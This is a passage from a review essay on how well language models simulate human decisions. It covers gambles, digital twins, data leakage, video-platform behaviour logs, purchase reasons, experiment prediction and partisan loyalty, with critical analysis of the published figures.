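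*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning before answering pushes models' own choices towards expected value. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B, the small model the researchers studied most closely, switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average became higher. But it was far from rational in other tests. It almost always chose a bet with known odds over an equivalent bet with unknown odds, a preference that people share but hold less rigidly. It also reversed the endowment effect, people's tendency to put a higher price on something once they own it. When the researchers told it to act as though it were afraid, it never gambled.

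The most useful comparison of reasoning and conversational models is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. The human figure is low partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to ignore expected value. The gambles were also all versions of three basic pairs, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

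Conversational models were slightly better stand-ins for people, but none of the leading models closely matched people's choices. The highest correlation was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model whose choices depart further from expected value doesn't necessarily choose more like people.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, such as 15 wins and 5 losses. All the leading models then followed expected value less closely and chose more like the human participants, with a dramatic shift in the conversational models. The change had the opposite effect on people, who followed expected value more closely. Everyday choices rarely come with stated odds. The tired cook from the introduction has at most a rough memory of how earlier dinners turned out, so results from gambles with stated odds may overstate how much a model would expect the cook to calculate.

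A model can play a game well without playing it as people do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models a game in which a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes. The player sees how many boxes are each colour, guesses the colour of the box with the coin and decides how much to bet. All five models chose the more common colour almost every time, while people often didn't when the split was close to even. People bet little when the split was 6 to 4 and much more when it was 9 to 1. The models adjusted their bets less, and OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds.

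Li and colleagues describe this betting as rigid. It also maximizes expected value, provided a win pays as much as a loss costs. Even at 6 to 4 the bet makes money on average, so a player who cares only about the average should stake as much as possible every time. This doesn't explain the behavior of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which typically bet less than 30% and scored worse than the human participants.

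### One careful person or a thousand different ones

A language model that switches suddenly between options can seem to calculate more than people do, even if each person chooses just as consistently. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, repeated an earlier experiment with people applying for call-centre work. Each applicant chose, at varying wages, between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home. As pay for the alternative fell, the share of applicants choosing the office job rose gradually, whereas language models switched to it abruptly.

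The change could be gradual even if every applicant chose consistently, because applicants value working from home differently. One might always accept $1 an hour less to do it and another $4 less, and many such applicants together would produce a smooth curve. The language models answered as if every applicant put the same price on working from home, so they underestimated how much people differ. Some applicants did choose carelessly. The original experimenters estimated that 25–30% weren't paying attention, and everyone who fits a curve to these data first removes that group. A prediction of how many people would choose each option would need to include them.

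Saxena and colleagues got better results from decision models, a newer kind of AI that returns a probability for each option on a list and writes no text. The best of these reproduced the gradual shift. They also matched the spread of human answers more closely than language models did in a spending survey and several economic games, though language models better matched the most common answer in the games.

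### Digital twins that know the answers

The clearest direct evidence that simulated people know and calculate too much comes from Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins. Although the model was instructed to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases", the twins were much more accurate than their human counterparts about fees and surcharges, and understood better how recommendation algorithms work. They were also more likely to say that they choose what they watch or click to influence what a platform recommends next. On questions about using numbers in business decisions, they picked the recommended behaviour much more often than people did.

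One of the new studies used a classic marketing trick called the attraction effect. Suppose a shop sells a cheap basic printer and an expensive good one, then adds a third that costs as much as the good one but is worse. Nobody should buy the third printer, but it makes the good one look like a bargain, so more people choose the good one. The 501 people in the study showed this effect with newly written products, but their twins did not. However, the twins chose the favoured product far more often than people did even without the extra option, which may have left little room for that product's share to increase.

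The same study tested the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes people prefer the one that is now in the middle. Peng and colleagues treat the lack of this effect in the twins' answers as one sign that the twins are hyper-rational, but the people didn't show the effect overall either. It appeared only among those who took longer to answer. So at least this bias doesn't seem to come from a lack of thought, and a model that expected people to reflect more should, if anything, have predicted more of it.

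### Why textbook biases are weak evidence

People often stick with whatever option they already have, and a famous 2003 experiment showed this default effect for organ donation. Peng and colleagues gave 600 people and their twins the original wording. When being a donor was the default, 88% of the twins remained donors, compared with 61% of the people. The twins showed a strong default effect, while the people showed no reliable effect. The researchers then tested a less famous scenario, in which an electricity customer starts out with either a green supplier or a cheaper one. This time the people showed a large default effect and the twins showed no reliable one.

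The likely explanation is leakage, which means that a model repeats a published finding from its training data instead of modelling the behaviour. The organ donation experiment appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model that recognises it can give the published result even if it doesn't generally expect people to stick with defaults. The green energy scenario also came from a published paper, with only the company names changed, but that experiment is less well known. The results fit the leakage explanation well, though two scenarios aren't enough to confirm it.

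Another of Peng and colleagues' studies gives similar evidence. Earlier research had found that people share less false news after someone reminds them to think about accuracy. In the new study, which used entertainment headlines, the reminder had no reliable effect on people's willingness to share false stories. The twins mispredicted these people because they responded to the reminder as the earlier research would predict.

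Leakage makes textbook biases, such as the one in the bat-and-ball puzzle, poor evidence of whether a model understands how people behave or is rational. The model's training text includes articles that give the common human answer and usually explain the correct one too, so the model could produce either answer by repeating them.

Many tests of older models have this problem. Bini and colleagues gave standard questions from psychology papers to several families of models. More advanced models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, such as the gambles with gains and losses. Claude 3 Opus gave humanlike answers to four of six questions, and the older Claude 2 to one. More advanced models were also more often correct on questions about probability and evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. Bini and colleagues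 suggest that human feedback in training explains the first pattern, and more data and computing power the second. But both patterns could also appear if more advanced models had memorized more of the psychology literature.

Leakage can't explain the models' bias towards expected value. The gambles that Liu and colleagues used were already public, together with people's answers. If the models had memorised those answers, their predictions would have been closer to what people chose.

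### Too rational or differently irrational?

Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly ignore details that make no difference to the outcome, as models that were simply too rational would. But the conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers listed the same two gambles in a different order, and they were more sensitive than people to whether a gamble was worded as a gain or a loss. People's sensitivity to this wording was closer to that of the reasoning models.

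Experiments with games also count against the idea that models expect people to be calculating and selfish. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines (2026)* reviews experiments in which models and people played the same games. In one, players guess a number, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average guess, such as two-thirds, wins. Models choose numbers closer to the theoretical solution than people do, which suggests more calculation. But when one player decides how to divide a sum of money, models share it more fairly than people do. They also cooperate more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other. Predicting human behaviour from these choices would overestimate how generous and cooperative people are, as well as how much they calculate.

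The most detailed test of how models depart from rational choice is *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026). Twelve models chose between a standard and a more expensive version of 100 products, from jam to kitchen knives. Before each choice, the models read about a situation that suggested either pleasure or practicality. For example, the buyer was either treating themselves or making an ordinary purchase, or was paying either with a gift card or from a bank account. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive version when the situation suggested pleasure.

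Part of this response is sensible, because a shopper who wants a treat probably cares more about quality, and a good salesperson would also suggest the better jam. The gift card is a cleaner test, because the buyer could keep whatever they didn't spend. The gift card still made the models choose the expensive product 36% more often. In another test on seven of the models, Sun and colleagues put descriptions of eight unrelated purchases before the question. The models chose the expensive product 74% of the time when all eight suggested pleasure, compared with 49% when all eight suggested practicality. Someone calculating carefully would have no reason to let a shopper's earlier purchase of paint affect the choice of jam.

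These shifts resemble people's, but the models mostly seem to have reached them differently. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that pleasure makes people care less about price and more about quality. They varied the price and quality of the expensive product in small steps and measured how strongly each model responded. In the ten of 12 models that allowed this measurement, sensitivity to price and sensitivity to quality both changed as predicted in only 26% of the combinations of model and situation. Only one of the two changed as predicted in 62%, and both changed in the opposite direction in 12%.

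The 26% figure would be stronger evidence if people had answered the same questions. Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and with earlier studies of shoppers, so some of the mismatch could come from the theory. In some of these situations, real people might not change in both ways either. Still, the same description made one model more sensitive to price and another less, so the models can't all be right about people.

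More capable models weren't reliably less sensitive to the situation. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash responded to it more strongly than most of the other models. Turning on reasoning in four Qwen models didn't shrink the effect in any of them and increased it in two. So reasoning makes a model follow expected value when the prompt contains the odds, but it doesn't remove the influence of a gift card.

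"Too rational" is a fair description of simulated people who answer factual questions, and of models that reason about gambles with stated odds. Elsewhere, "differently irrational" fits better, because the models have their own quirks about order, wording, generosity and context, which only sometimes push a choice in the same direction as human quirks do. Someone who uses a model to predict people therefore can't correct its predictions by assuming that real people will be somewhat less sensible than simulated ones.

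## Can models predict what people actually do?

Most of the evidence so far comes from questionnaires and choices in experiments. People can answer honestly and then not do what they said, as the cook did between Sunday and Wednesday. Psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap.

### Intending and doing

Sheeran (2002), in *Intention–Behavior Relations*, pooled earlier reviews covering 422 studies and found that people's intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in what they later did. That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. In studies of behaviour such as exercise and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act didn't, whereas only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did. The gap between intention and behaviour therefore came mostly from people who didn't act on their intentions. Few people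 go to a cancer screening on impulse, though, so the pattern might be different for behaviour like snacking.

A correlation doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore reviewed 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. The effect on behaviour was smaller in circumstances that favour habits.

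Comparing a model's answers with survey answers can't reveal this gap. Suppose 80 out of 100 people say they will exercise next week, and Sheeran's percentages hold. About 42 of the 80 will exercise, and so will one or two of the other 20, for a total of about 44. A simulated sample in which 80 people say yes would match the survey perfectly, but nearly double the number who will exercise. A sample with only 44 yes answers would predict the behaviour well but wouldn't match the survey.

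### Three months of logs from Kuaishou

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a test built from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. People use the app to watch short videos and live streams, search, shop and write to sellers' customer service. The logs cover what 200 users did in the app from September to November 2025. To choose them, the researchers grouped users by traits such as age, interests and activity, and picked the most typical member of each group.

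For each prediction, a model received a short profile (for example, a woman aged 31–40 with a partner and children), a history of the user's actions, and a description of what the user was looking at. Many questions were yes or no, such as whether the user would like a video, comment on a stream or put a product in the basket. Others asked how long the user would watch, or what the user would write next to customer service. The researchers tested eleven models on 6,000 such tasks.

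Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an overall score of 44.55 out of 100. Human annotators, who did 100 tasks for each part of the app, scored 56.11. The overall score averages six quite different measures, including another model's grades for the customer-service messages, so the yes-or-no questions are easier to interpret. The researchers scored these with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted actions that really happened) and recall (the share of real actions that the model predicted):

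F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows how well models predict likes, comments and other actions users take while watching videos. Users took these actions about 9% of the time, so a model that always predicts "no" is usually right. It still scores zero because it never predicts an action.

| Predictor | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | about 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.3 |
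| GPT-5.2 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.1 |
| Human annotators | 50.2 |

The models did little better on shopping, where none scored above 36.1 on predicting whether users would put products in the basket or buy them. Raising the limit on each user's history from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens did not consistently improve predictions for the 66 users with the longest records. Similarly, 500 survey answers added little to the accuracy of the digital twins.

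The simulated users also resembled each other too much. Chen and colleagues measured how much each user's rates of liking, buying and so on changed between the first and second half of the record, and compared this with how much users differed from one another. Among real users, the change over time was about 0.29 times as large as the difference between users. Among simulated users it was 0.7 to 0.87 times as large, so they differed from each other only slightly more than each one changed over time.

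### Predicting too much action

Chen and colleagues report that real users acted on fewer than 10% of occasions in one part of the study and on 7–15% in another. All the models predicted more action than that, an error the researchers call hyper-activity. They report that Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated users' actions by 40–60%, but don't say whether they mean percentage points. If the true rate is 9%, the models predicted action about 14% of the time if the overestimate is relative, or more than half the time if it is in percentage points.

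The difference matters because the human annotators overpredicted action too. Their precision and recall on the video tasks imply that they predicted action about 13% of the time, when the real rate was 9%. On the lower reading, those two models overpredicted action no more than people did. The researchers describe the models' rates as "substantially higher" than the real ones, which fits the higher reading better.

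In one example, a man over 50 watched a video about stone-ground flour to the end. Three hours later he opened a page selling the flour, and nine of the eleven models predicted that he would put it in his basket, but he didn't. He had reached the page from his list of orders, so he may already have bought some.

Under-dispersion can't explain this kind of error, because a model that always gave the most likely answer would almost always predict that the user does nothing. The prompt may be partly responsible. It instructed the models to analyse the motivations behind the user's past behaviour and then simulate the user's decision, but someone scrolling through videos rarely makes a decision about each one. The models came up with a good reason for the man to want flour, but people don't act on most such reasons.

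In OmniBehavior, the models predicted too much action, which is almost the opposite of underpredicting impulse. Tapping "like" takes a fraction of a second and very little thought, so models that overestimated self-control would probably have predicted too few likes and purchases. Instead, they underestimated how often people passively ignore what they see. The cook, lying on the sofa after the pizza, might scroll past forty videos without liking any of them or deciding not to. This behaviour is also non-deliberative, so OmniBehavior supports the claim that models mispredict what people do without thinking, but not the claim that they overestimate self-control.

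### Customers who say please

Real messages to Kuaishou's customer service were often angry, while the simulated messages were mostly neutral or pleasant. Real customers often used words such as "refund", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up", while phrases like "could you" and "may I ask" were more common in the simulated messages. Chen and colleagues attribute the politeness to alignment training, but they didn't compare these models with base models, which would have tested that explanation. Real customers may have been even angrier than the comparison shows, because the researchers removed interactions that a model flagged as harmful, such as hate speech.

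Models can write angry messages when the customer is already angry. In one example, a customer whose electric comb hadn't arrived threatened to have Kuaishou fine the seller. In the real next message, the customer only complained that the comb still hadn't shipped. Most of the models wrote something harsher. GPT-4o's message included a question about whether the staff were pretending to be deaf, and several others included threats to file a complaint, although Gemini 3 Flash's began with an apology. The researchers chose this case for its extreme dissatisfaction, so it doesn't contradict the averages. It suggests that models may have more trouble predicting when a customer will become angry than imitating one who already is.

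*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* reports that models have some ability to predict how people react to posts. Matching the emotional tone of what people write is a different task, and the Kuaishou messages are more direct evidence about it.

### People can't picture it either

A model that mispredicts behaviour may still do as well as a person would. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, tested this with data from four earlier studies of health apps. Three of the apps helped people prepare to quit smoking, and the fourth set them challenges for mental well-being. Each prompt gave a few facts about a user, for example that they thought preparing to quit was unimportant, felt confident about doing it and wouldn't much appreciate feedback from a person. It then described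 what the app did next, such as sending the user feedback from a person. In the smoking studies, the model predicted how much effort the user would put into an exercise, from 0 to 10, and how the user's state would change. For the well-being app, it predicted whether the user would complete the challenge.

The researchers gave the same descriptions to human raters, and the best of the five models generally did about as well as the raters. Between 40 and 200 real observations of each of the app's actions were enough to give better estimates than any model or the raters. In the study of persuasive messages, the raters predicted effort less accurately than a rule that assumed everyone would put in the average amount.

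Albers and colleagues attribute the remaining error to a "gap between envisioning and actually doing behavior" that isn't specific to language models. That is plausible, but perhaps nobody could predict much from so few facts, however good their imagination. Some raters said afterwards that they would have needed to know more about the person. The models and the raters also may have made different mistakes, even though their scores were similar.

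In OmniBehavior, human annotators had long histories to work from and did clearly better than models, even though the models were newer than the ones Albers and colleagues tested. People may be better than models at using a detailed record of someone's behaviour, but no better when they have only a few details.

### Simulated reasons for buying sunscreen

If models often go wrong by finding a reason to act and assuming that people act on it, we should test the reasons themselves. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) showed 94 Indian women descriptions of three sunscreens: an Ayurvedic product for 499 rupees, one from a dermatologist for 699, and a Korean one for 1,299. The women rated how likely they were to buy each one, from 1 to 5, and wrote down why.

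The researchers used language models to sort the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and how the product would feel in daily use. Each reason could count for the purchase, against it or not at all. An ordinary statistical model then predicted the ratings. Given only a woman's profile and the product description, it was off by 0.863 points on average. Adding her own reasons reduced the error to 0.625.

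Pandey and Jajoo then had a GPT-5-family model guess the reasons from the profile and the product description, without seeing what the woman had written. They tested these guesses on 30 difficult cases.

| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| The woman's own reasons | 1.278 |
| No reasons | 1.760 |
| Real reasons from a randomly chosen answer | 1.853 |
| Simulated reasons | 2.276 |

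So the simulated reasons were worse than no reasons. They often repeated the product's selling points, even for women who rejected those points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough, but a model given a sunscreen description that mentions turmeric may list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy. A model that treats selling points as reasons to buy would probably also predict that the man on Kuaishou would buy the flour.

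The model also produced too many reasons. It included about 63% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of the reasons it listed matched theirs, which implies that it listed roughly three times as many as they did. This is some evidence that models overestimate how many considerations people weigh, although a woman who wrote one line about the price may have had other reasons she didn't write down.

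The test has other weaknesses. The women reported an intention, and nobody checked whether they bought any sunscreen. They also wrote their reasons after giving the rating, so some may be justifications for a choice based on a feeling. Such reasons would still help predict the rating, because the women wrote them to explain it. The study therefore shows that the model couldn't reproduce the women's explanations, which may differ from their motives.

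### Survey experiments and field experiments

Models look much better when the task is to predict the average result of an experiment. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The simulated treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage of results into the training data can't be the whole explanation.

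However, the predicted effects were too large. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, puts them at around twice the real size. Correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments at once), though comparable to those of expert forecasters. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in foreign-policy experiments with individuals and groups. The simulated participants responded in the same direction as people, but the size of an effect could be wrong.

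A model can predict effects fairly well and still be badly wrong about behaviour, because an effect is a difference between two groups. Suppose a reminder raises the share of people who go to the gym from 10% to 12%, and a model predicts a rise from 50% to 54%. The predicted effect is in the right direction and twice the real size, but the model also predicts more than four times as many people at the gym as actually go. Comparing only the effects would miss that error. Realistic answers may not guarantee accurate effects either. Li and Ji (2026) point out that researchers often judge simulated effects by how closely the individual answers resemble human ones, although it was unknown whether this resemblance predicts accuracy.

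Field experiments are a better test because they measure what people do in everyday settings. *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen and Hu, 2024) applied a model to 15 well-cited papers and reached 66% accuracy when the model took the role of an observer. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reached 78% on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. Experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were the hardest to predict.

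These percentages can't be compared directly with the correlation for survey experiments, and they probably overstate the models' accuracy. Leakage is a serious concern with famous papers. Journals also tend to publish interventions that worked, so a model could do well by predicting that every intervention works.

### Impulse, craving and addiction

None of these studies isolates impulsive behavior. Some of the purchases on Kuaishou were surely impulsive, but the logs don't show which ones. Chen and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar actions back through users' histories and found that more than 60% depended on cues from more than three days earlier. One user searched for the phone brand Xiaomi and made a purchase after 12 days of related videos and streams.

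This is only weak evidence that most purchases weren't impulsive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from each purchase and searched backwards for what had led to it, and people then checked its work. A record of thousands of actions will often contain something that fits. People can also see a product many times over two weeks and then buy it on a whim. A direct test would compare predictions for planned purchases with predictions for purchases people hadn't intended an hour earlier.

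The studies of smoking apps recorded how much effort people put into exercises that prepared them to quit. They didn't measure craving or whether anyone smoked, so a model could predict that effort perfectly and still fail to predict when someone will light a cigarette.

OmniBehavior's data cleaning may have removed some evidence of compulsion. To exclude idle playback, the paper discarded any viewing of a live stream that lasted longer than about two hours and 40 minutes. Some of those viewers had probably left the stream playing unattended, but others may have been unable to stop watching.

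## Do models understate or exaggerate group loyalty?

Many people decide how to vote or what to think of a new law by following their party, religion or ethnic group, without weighing the issue themselves. A model that describes people as more reflective than they are will probably underestimate how often this happens. For example, its simulated Republicans would judge a Democratic proposal on its merits, and its simulated Democrats would be about as generous to a Republican stranger as to a Democratic one.

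Much of the evidence suggests that models exaggerate group loyalty. When a prompt gives a person's party, models often portray that person as more partisan than real party members are. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Democrats and Republicans in the United States, so much less is known about loyalty to a religion or an ethnic group.

### Simulated partisans are too alike

In 2023, researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, answer as 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies survey. The prompt included each person's party, ideology, age and race, and the model rated groups such as liberals, Muslims and Republicans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The averages for the whole public were close to the real ones. But simulated Democrats rated liberals warmer and conservatives colder than real Democrats did, and errors within such groups of respondents reached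 10 to 20 points.

The average simulated partisan was only slightly too hostile. Real partisans rated their own party about 55 points warmer than the other party, and simulated partisans about 60 points warmer. The error in the spread was much larger. The standard deviation was 31 points among people and 16 in the simulation, so the simulation produced far too few partisans who felt fairly warm towards the other party. These results are now dated, and they weren't stable even at the time. When the researchers repeated a simpler prompt three months later, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings had become warmer.

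Simulated votes also follow ideology too closely. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, had GPT-4o guess each person's ideology from demographic facts, on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), and then predict the person's vote. They fitted a logistic regression, in which each step on the scale multiplies the odds of a Republican vote by e^β. For real ANES voters β was 1.53, and for the simulated voters of 2024 it was 4.95:

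e^1.53 ≈ 4.6  and  e^4.95 ≈ 141

One step towards the conservative end multiplied the odds of a Republican vote by about five among real voters and by about 140 in the simulation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model's own guess about ideology was in the prompt when it chose a vote, whereas real voters answered separate questions about the two. But GPT-4o exaggerated other group differences too. Men favoured the Republicans by 2 percentage points in the real 2020 election and by 47.6 points in the simulation. Accurate totals can hide such errors. The same method put the Republican share among ANES respondents in 2016 at 46.8%, close to the real share of 47.7%.

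Models also reject the other party's positions when they take on a partisan identity. In *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o rated its agreement with political statements from −3 to +3. Telling it that it was a Republican who wanted smaller government raised its agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered its agreement with Democratic ones by 2.97. The fall may be larger only because GPT-4o had agreed strongly with the Democratic statements before and had further to fall. Both changes were much smaller when the prompt gave only the party's name. Dong and colleagues had no human answers to compare with GPT-4o's.

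### Portraits by outsiders

Peng and colleagues concluded that their digital twins relied on demographic stereotypes. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) suggest why models might do this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. People rarely state their race, gender or disability alongside what they write online, so a text that mentions a group may well have been written by an outsider. A model that answers as a member of the group may therefore give the answer that outsiders would expect.

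To test this, they recruited 3,200 participants and compared them with four models, including GPT-4, across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures to see which set of answers each model's were closer to.

When models were asked what life is like for members of a group, their answers as a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 of 24 for their answers as a person with impaired vision. The pattern was weaker for questions where identity is merely relevant, such as opinions on immigration, and disappeared when the task was to judge things like whether a message was offensive. As an example of an outsider-like answer, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration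 as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

Party was not among the 16 identities. The argument may apply less well to parties, since people often announce their politics online. But those who do so most may also have the most distorted picture of the other side. The Christian Post's *Highly educated Democrats not so smart when asked about Republicans, study finds* describes a November 2018 survey that asked 2,100 Americans how many members of the opposing party held various views. Strong partisans, heavy news consumers and highly educated Democrats misjudged the other party most. If such people wrote much of the political text in a model's training data, the model could exaggerate partisanship because it had learned from educated people. This is speculation, but it would explain how a model could write like an educated person and still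 portray partisans crudely.

### Base models often err the other way

Kang, Moon and colleagues tested whether simulated partisans misjudge each other the way real ones do in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025). They began with a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Their hostility gap is the difference between a party's ratings from its own members and from the other party's members. The table shows the range across both parties and, for the base models, across five models.

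| Respondents | Hostility gap |
|---|---|
| People | 1.61–1.63 |
| Base models, short description including party | 0.05–0.69 |
| Base models, long invented life story | 0.70–1.32 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning from notes on a life story | 1.26–1.49 |

Every simulation understated the gap, and base models given only a short description missed most of it. But a researcher who reported only Cohen's d, a common measure that divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, would conclude that GPT-4o exaggerates hostility. Cohen's d was about 2.2 for people and 3.7 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's averages were closer together than people's, but its d was larger because its answers varied only about half as much.

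The other two surveys gave mixed results. One asked how willing each party's supporters are to undermine democracy. GPT-4o slightly overstated the difference between what partisans expect of the other party and what that party's members say about themselves. In the second survey, people thought the opposing party viewed them more extremely than it did. GPT-4o understated this error for Republicans and reversed it for Democrats, while some base models given short descriptions greatly exaggerated it for Republicans.

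In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a stranger. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), much the same team, moved from opinions to these choices about money in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*. They simulated two studies in which players knew the stranger's party. In the 2019 study, real Democrats gave an average of 5.37 to fellow Democrats and 2.91 to Republicans. Across both parties, people gave an average of 2.40 more to their own side. Players simulated with Mistral-Small, a base model, gave 1.14 more, even though each had a long life story. In the 2014 study, the gap was 0.67 for people and 0.33 for the model.

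The model did even worse in one version of the trust game, where the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends and the second player decides how much to return. People sent 0.93 more to members of their own party, while the simulated players sent only 0.04 more.

These results fit the original prediction that models understate loyalty. But the errors nearly disappeared when Moon and colleagues added the year of the study and repeated reminders of the player's identity and party. Simulated favouritism in the dictator game rose to 2.38 for the 2019 study and 0.72 for the 2014 study. The model could evidently produce partisan behaviour, but it needed more than one mention of the party. It is less clear whether the model had become better at predicting loyalty, because repeatedly mentioning someone's party also hints that it should affect the answer.

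The instructions people received differed in the same way. In the 2019 dictator game, the instructions ended with a bold reminder of the other player's party. When Moon and colleagues gave the simulated players the 2019 instructions instead of the 2014 ones, favouritism rose by 1.18 on average. Changing the year from 2014 to 2019 raised it by only 0.40. The team behind the 2019 study had suggested that Americans had become more partisan. The simulation suggests the wording mattered more, though only an experiment with people could confirm that.

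### America in One Room

Loyalty can also change, and a useful simulation should predict what changes it. In a 2019 deliberative poll, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They read balanced briefings, talked in moderated small groups and heard from competing experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports large decreases in hostility between the parties. According to Stanford News (2021), the parties also moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most.

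In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used this event, America in One Room, to test five models. They simulated each participant using 13 attributes, such as party, age, education and state. The models answered the survey questions, then answered them again with balanced briefings in the prompt. In the main test, the models gave only a number, without step-by-step reasoning.

Five of the 72 questions measured hostility. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements about "those people", meaning the opposing party. Four statements were negative, such as that those people weren't thinking clearly. The fifth was that they had good reasons for their views. The table shows the average change across the five questions.

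| Respondents | Number | Change after briefing or deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 526 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

People became less hostile, but GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. The voters simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as people did, and DeepSeek's barely changed. Wali and Tayyab call the underlying problem self-sycophancy, meaning that a model conforms to its own stereotype of the person instead of reasoning from the briefing.

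The human figure of −0.21 is misleading, however, because the average treats agreement that the other side has good reasons as hostility, when it is a sign of goodwill. People's agreement with that statement rose by a full point. If we reverse the scale for that statement, the human change is −0.62 and Gemini's is −1.31, which is about twice the human change rather than 6.5 times. Reversing the scale hardly affects GPT-5.1's change, which becomes +0.53.

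Reversing that scale also lets us compare how hostile people and models were overall:

| Respondents | Hostility before | Hostility after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.2 | 4.9 |

GPT-5.1's simulated voters started out much less hostile than the real ones. The model wrongly predicted that information would increase hostility, but even after that increase, its simulated voters were slightly less hostile than real people who had just spent a weekend practising mutual understanding. GPT-5.1 therefore understated partisan hostility at both points.

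Part of the change did not depend on what the briefings said. When Wali and Tayyab replaced them with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as chess and the history of pasta, measured hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than it fell in people after the whole weekend. These articles gave no reason to be more tolerant of Republicans, so putting any long text before the question seems to change the answer. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the political briefings raised hostility by 1.25 points in GPT-5.1 and lowered it by 0.61 in Gemini, which happens to be almost exactly the corrected human change.

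The wording may also have confused the models. Someone taking the survey could tell from the context who "those people" were, but the models received each question separately, and the printed prompt doesn't identify the group. This ambiguity is worst for the 200 independents, who have no opposing party, and the hostility in GPT-5.1's answers rose most for them. Among Democrats and Republicans alone, it rose by about 0.39, but by only 0.24 when the researchers named the opposing party.

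They also asked these simulated partisans about their own party. GPT-5.1 became much less critical of it, by 1.09 points. Together with the 0.24, this looks like increased loyalty. Gemini became 0.42 points more critical of its own party and 0.34 points less critical of the other one. Wali and Tayyab say that Gemini follows a stereotype of people favouring their own party, but judging by these numbers, it seems to do the opposite.

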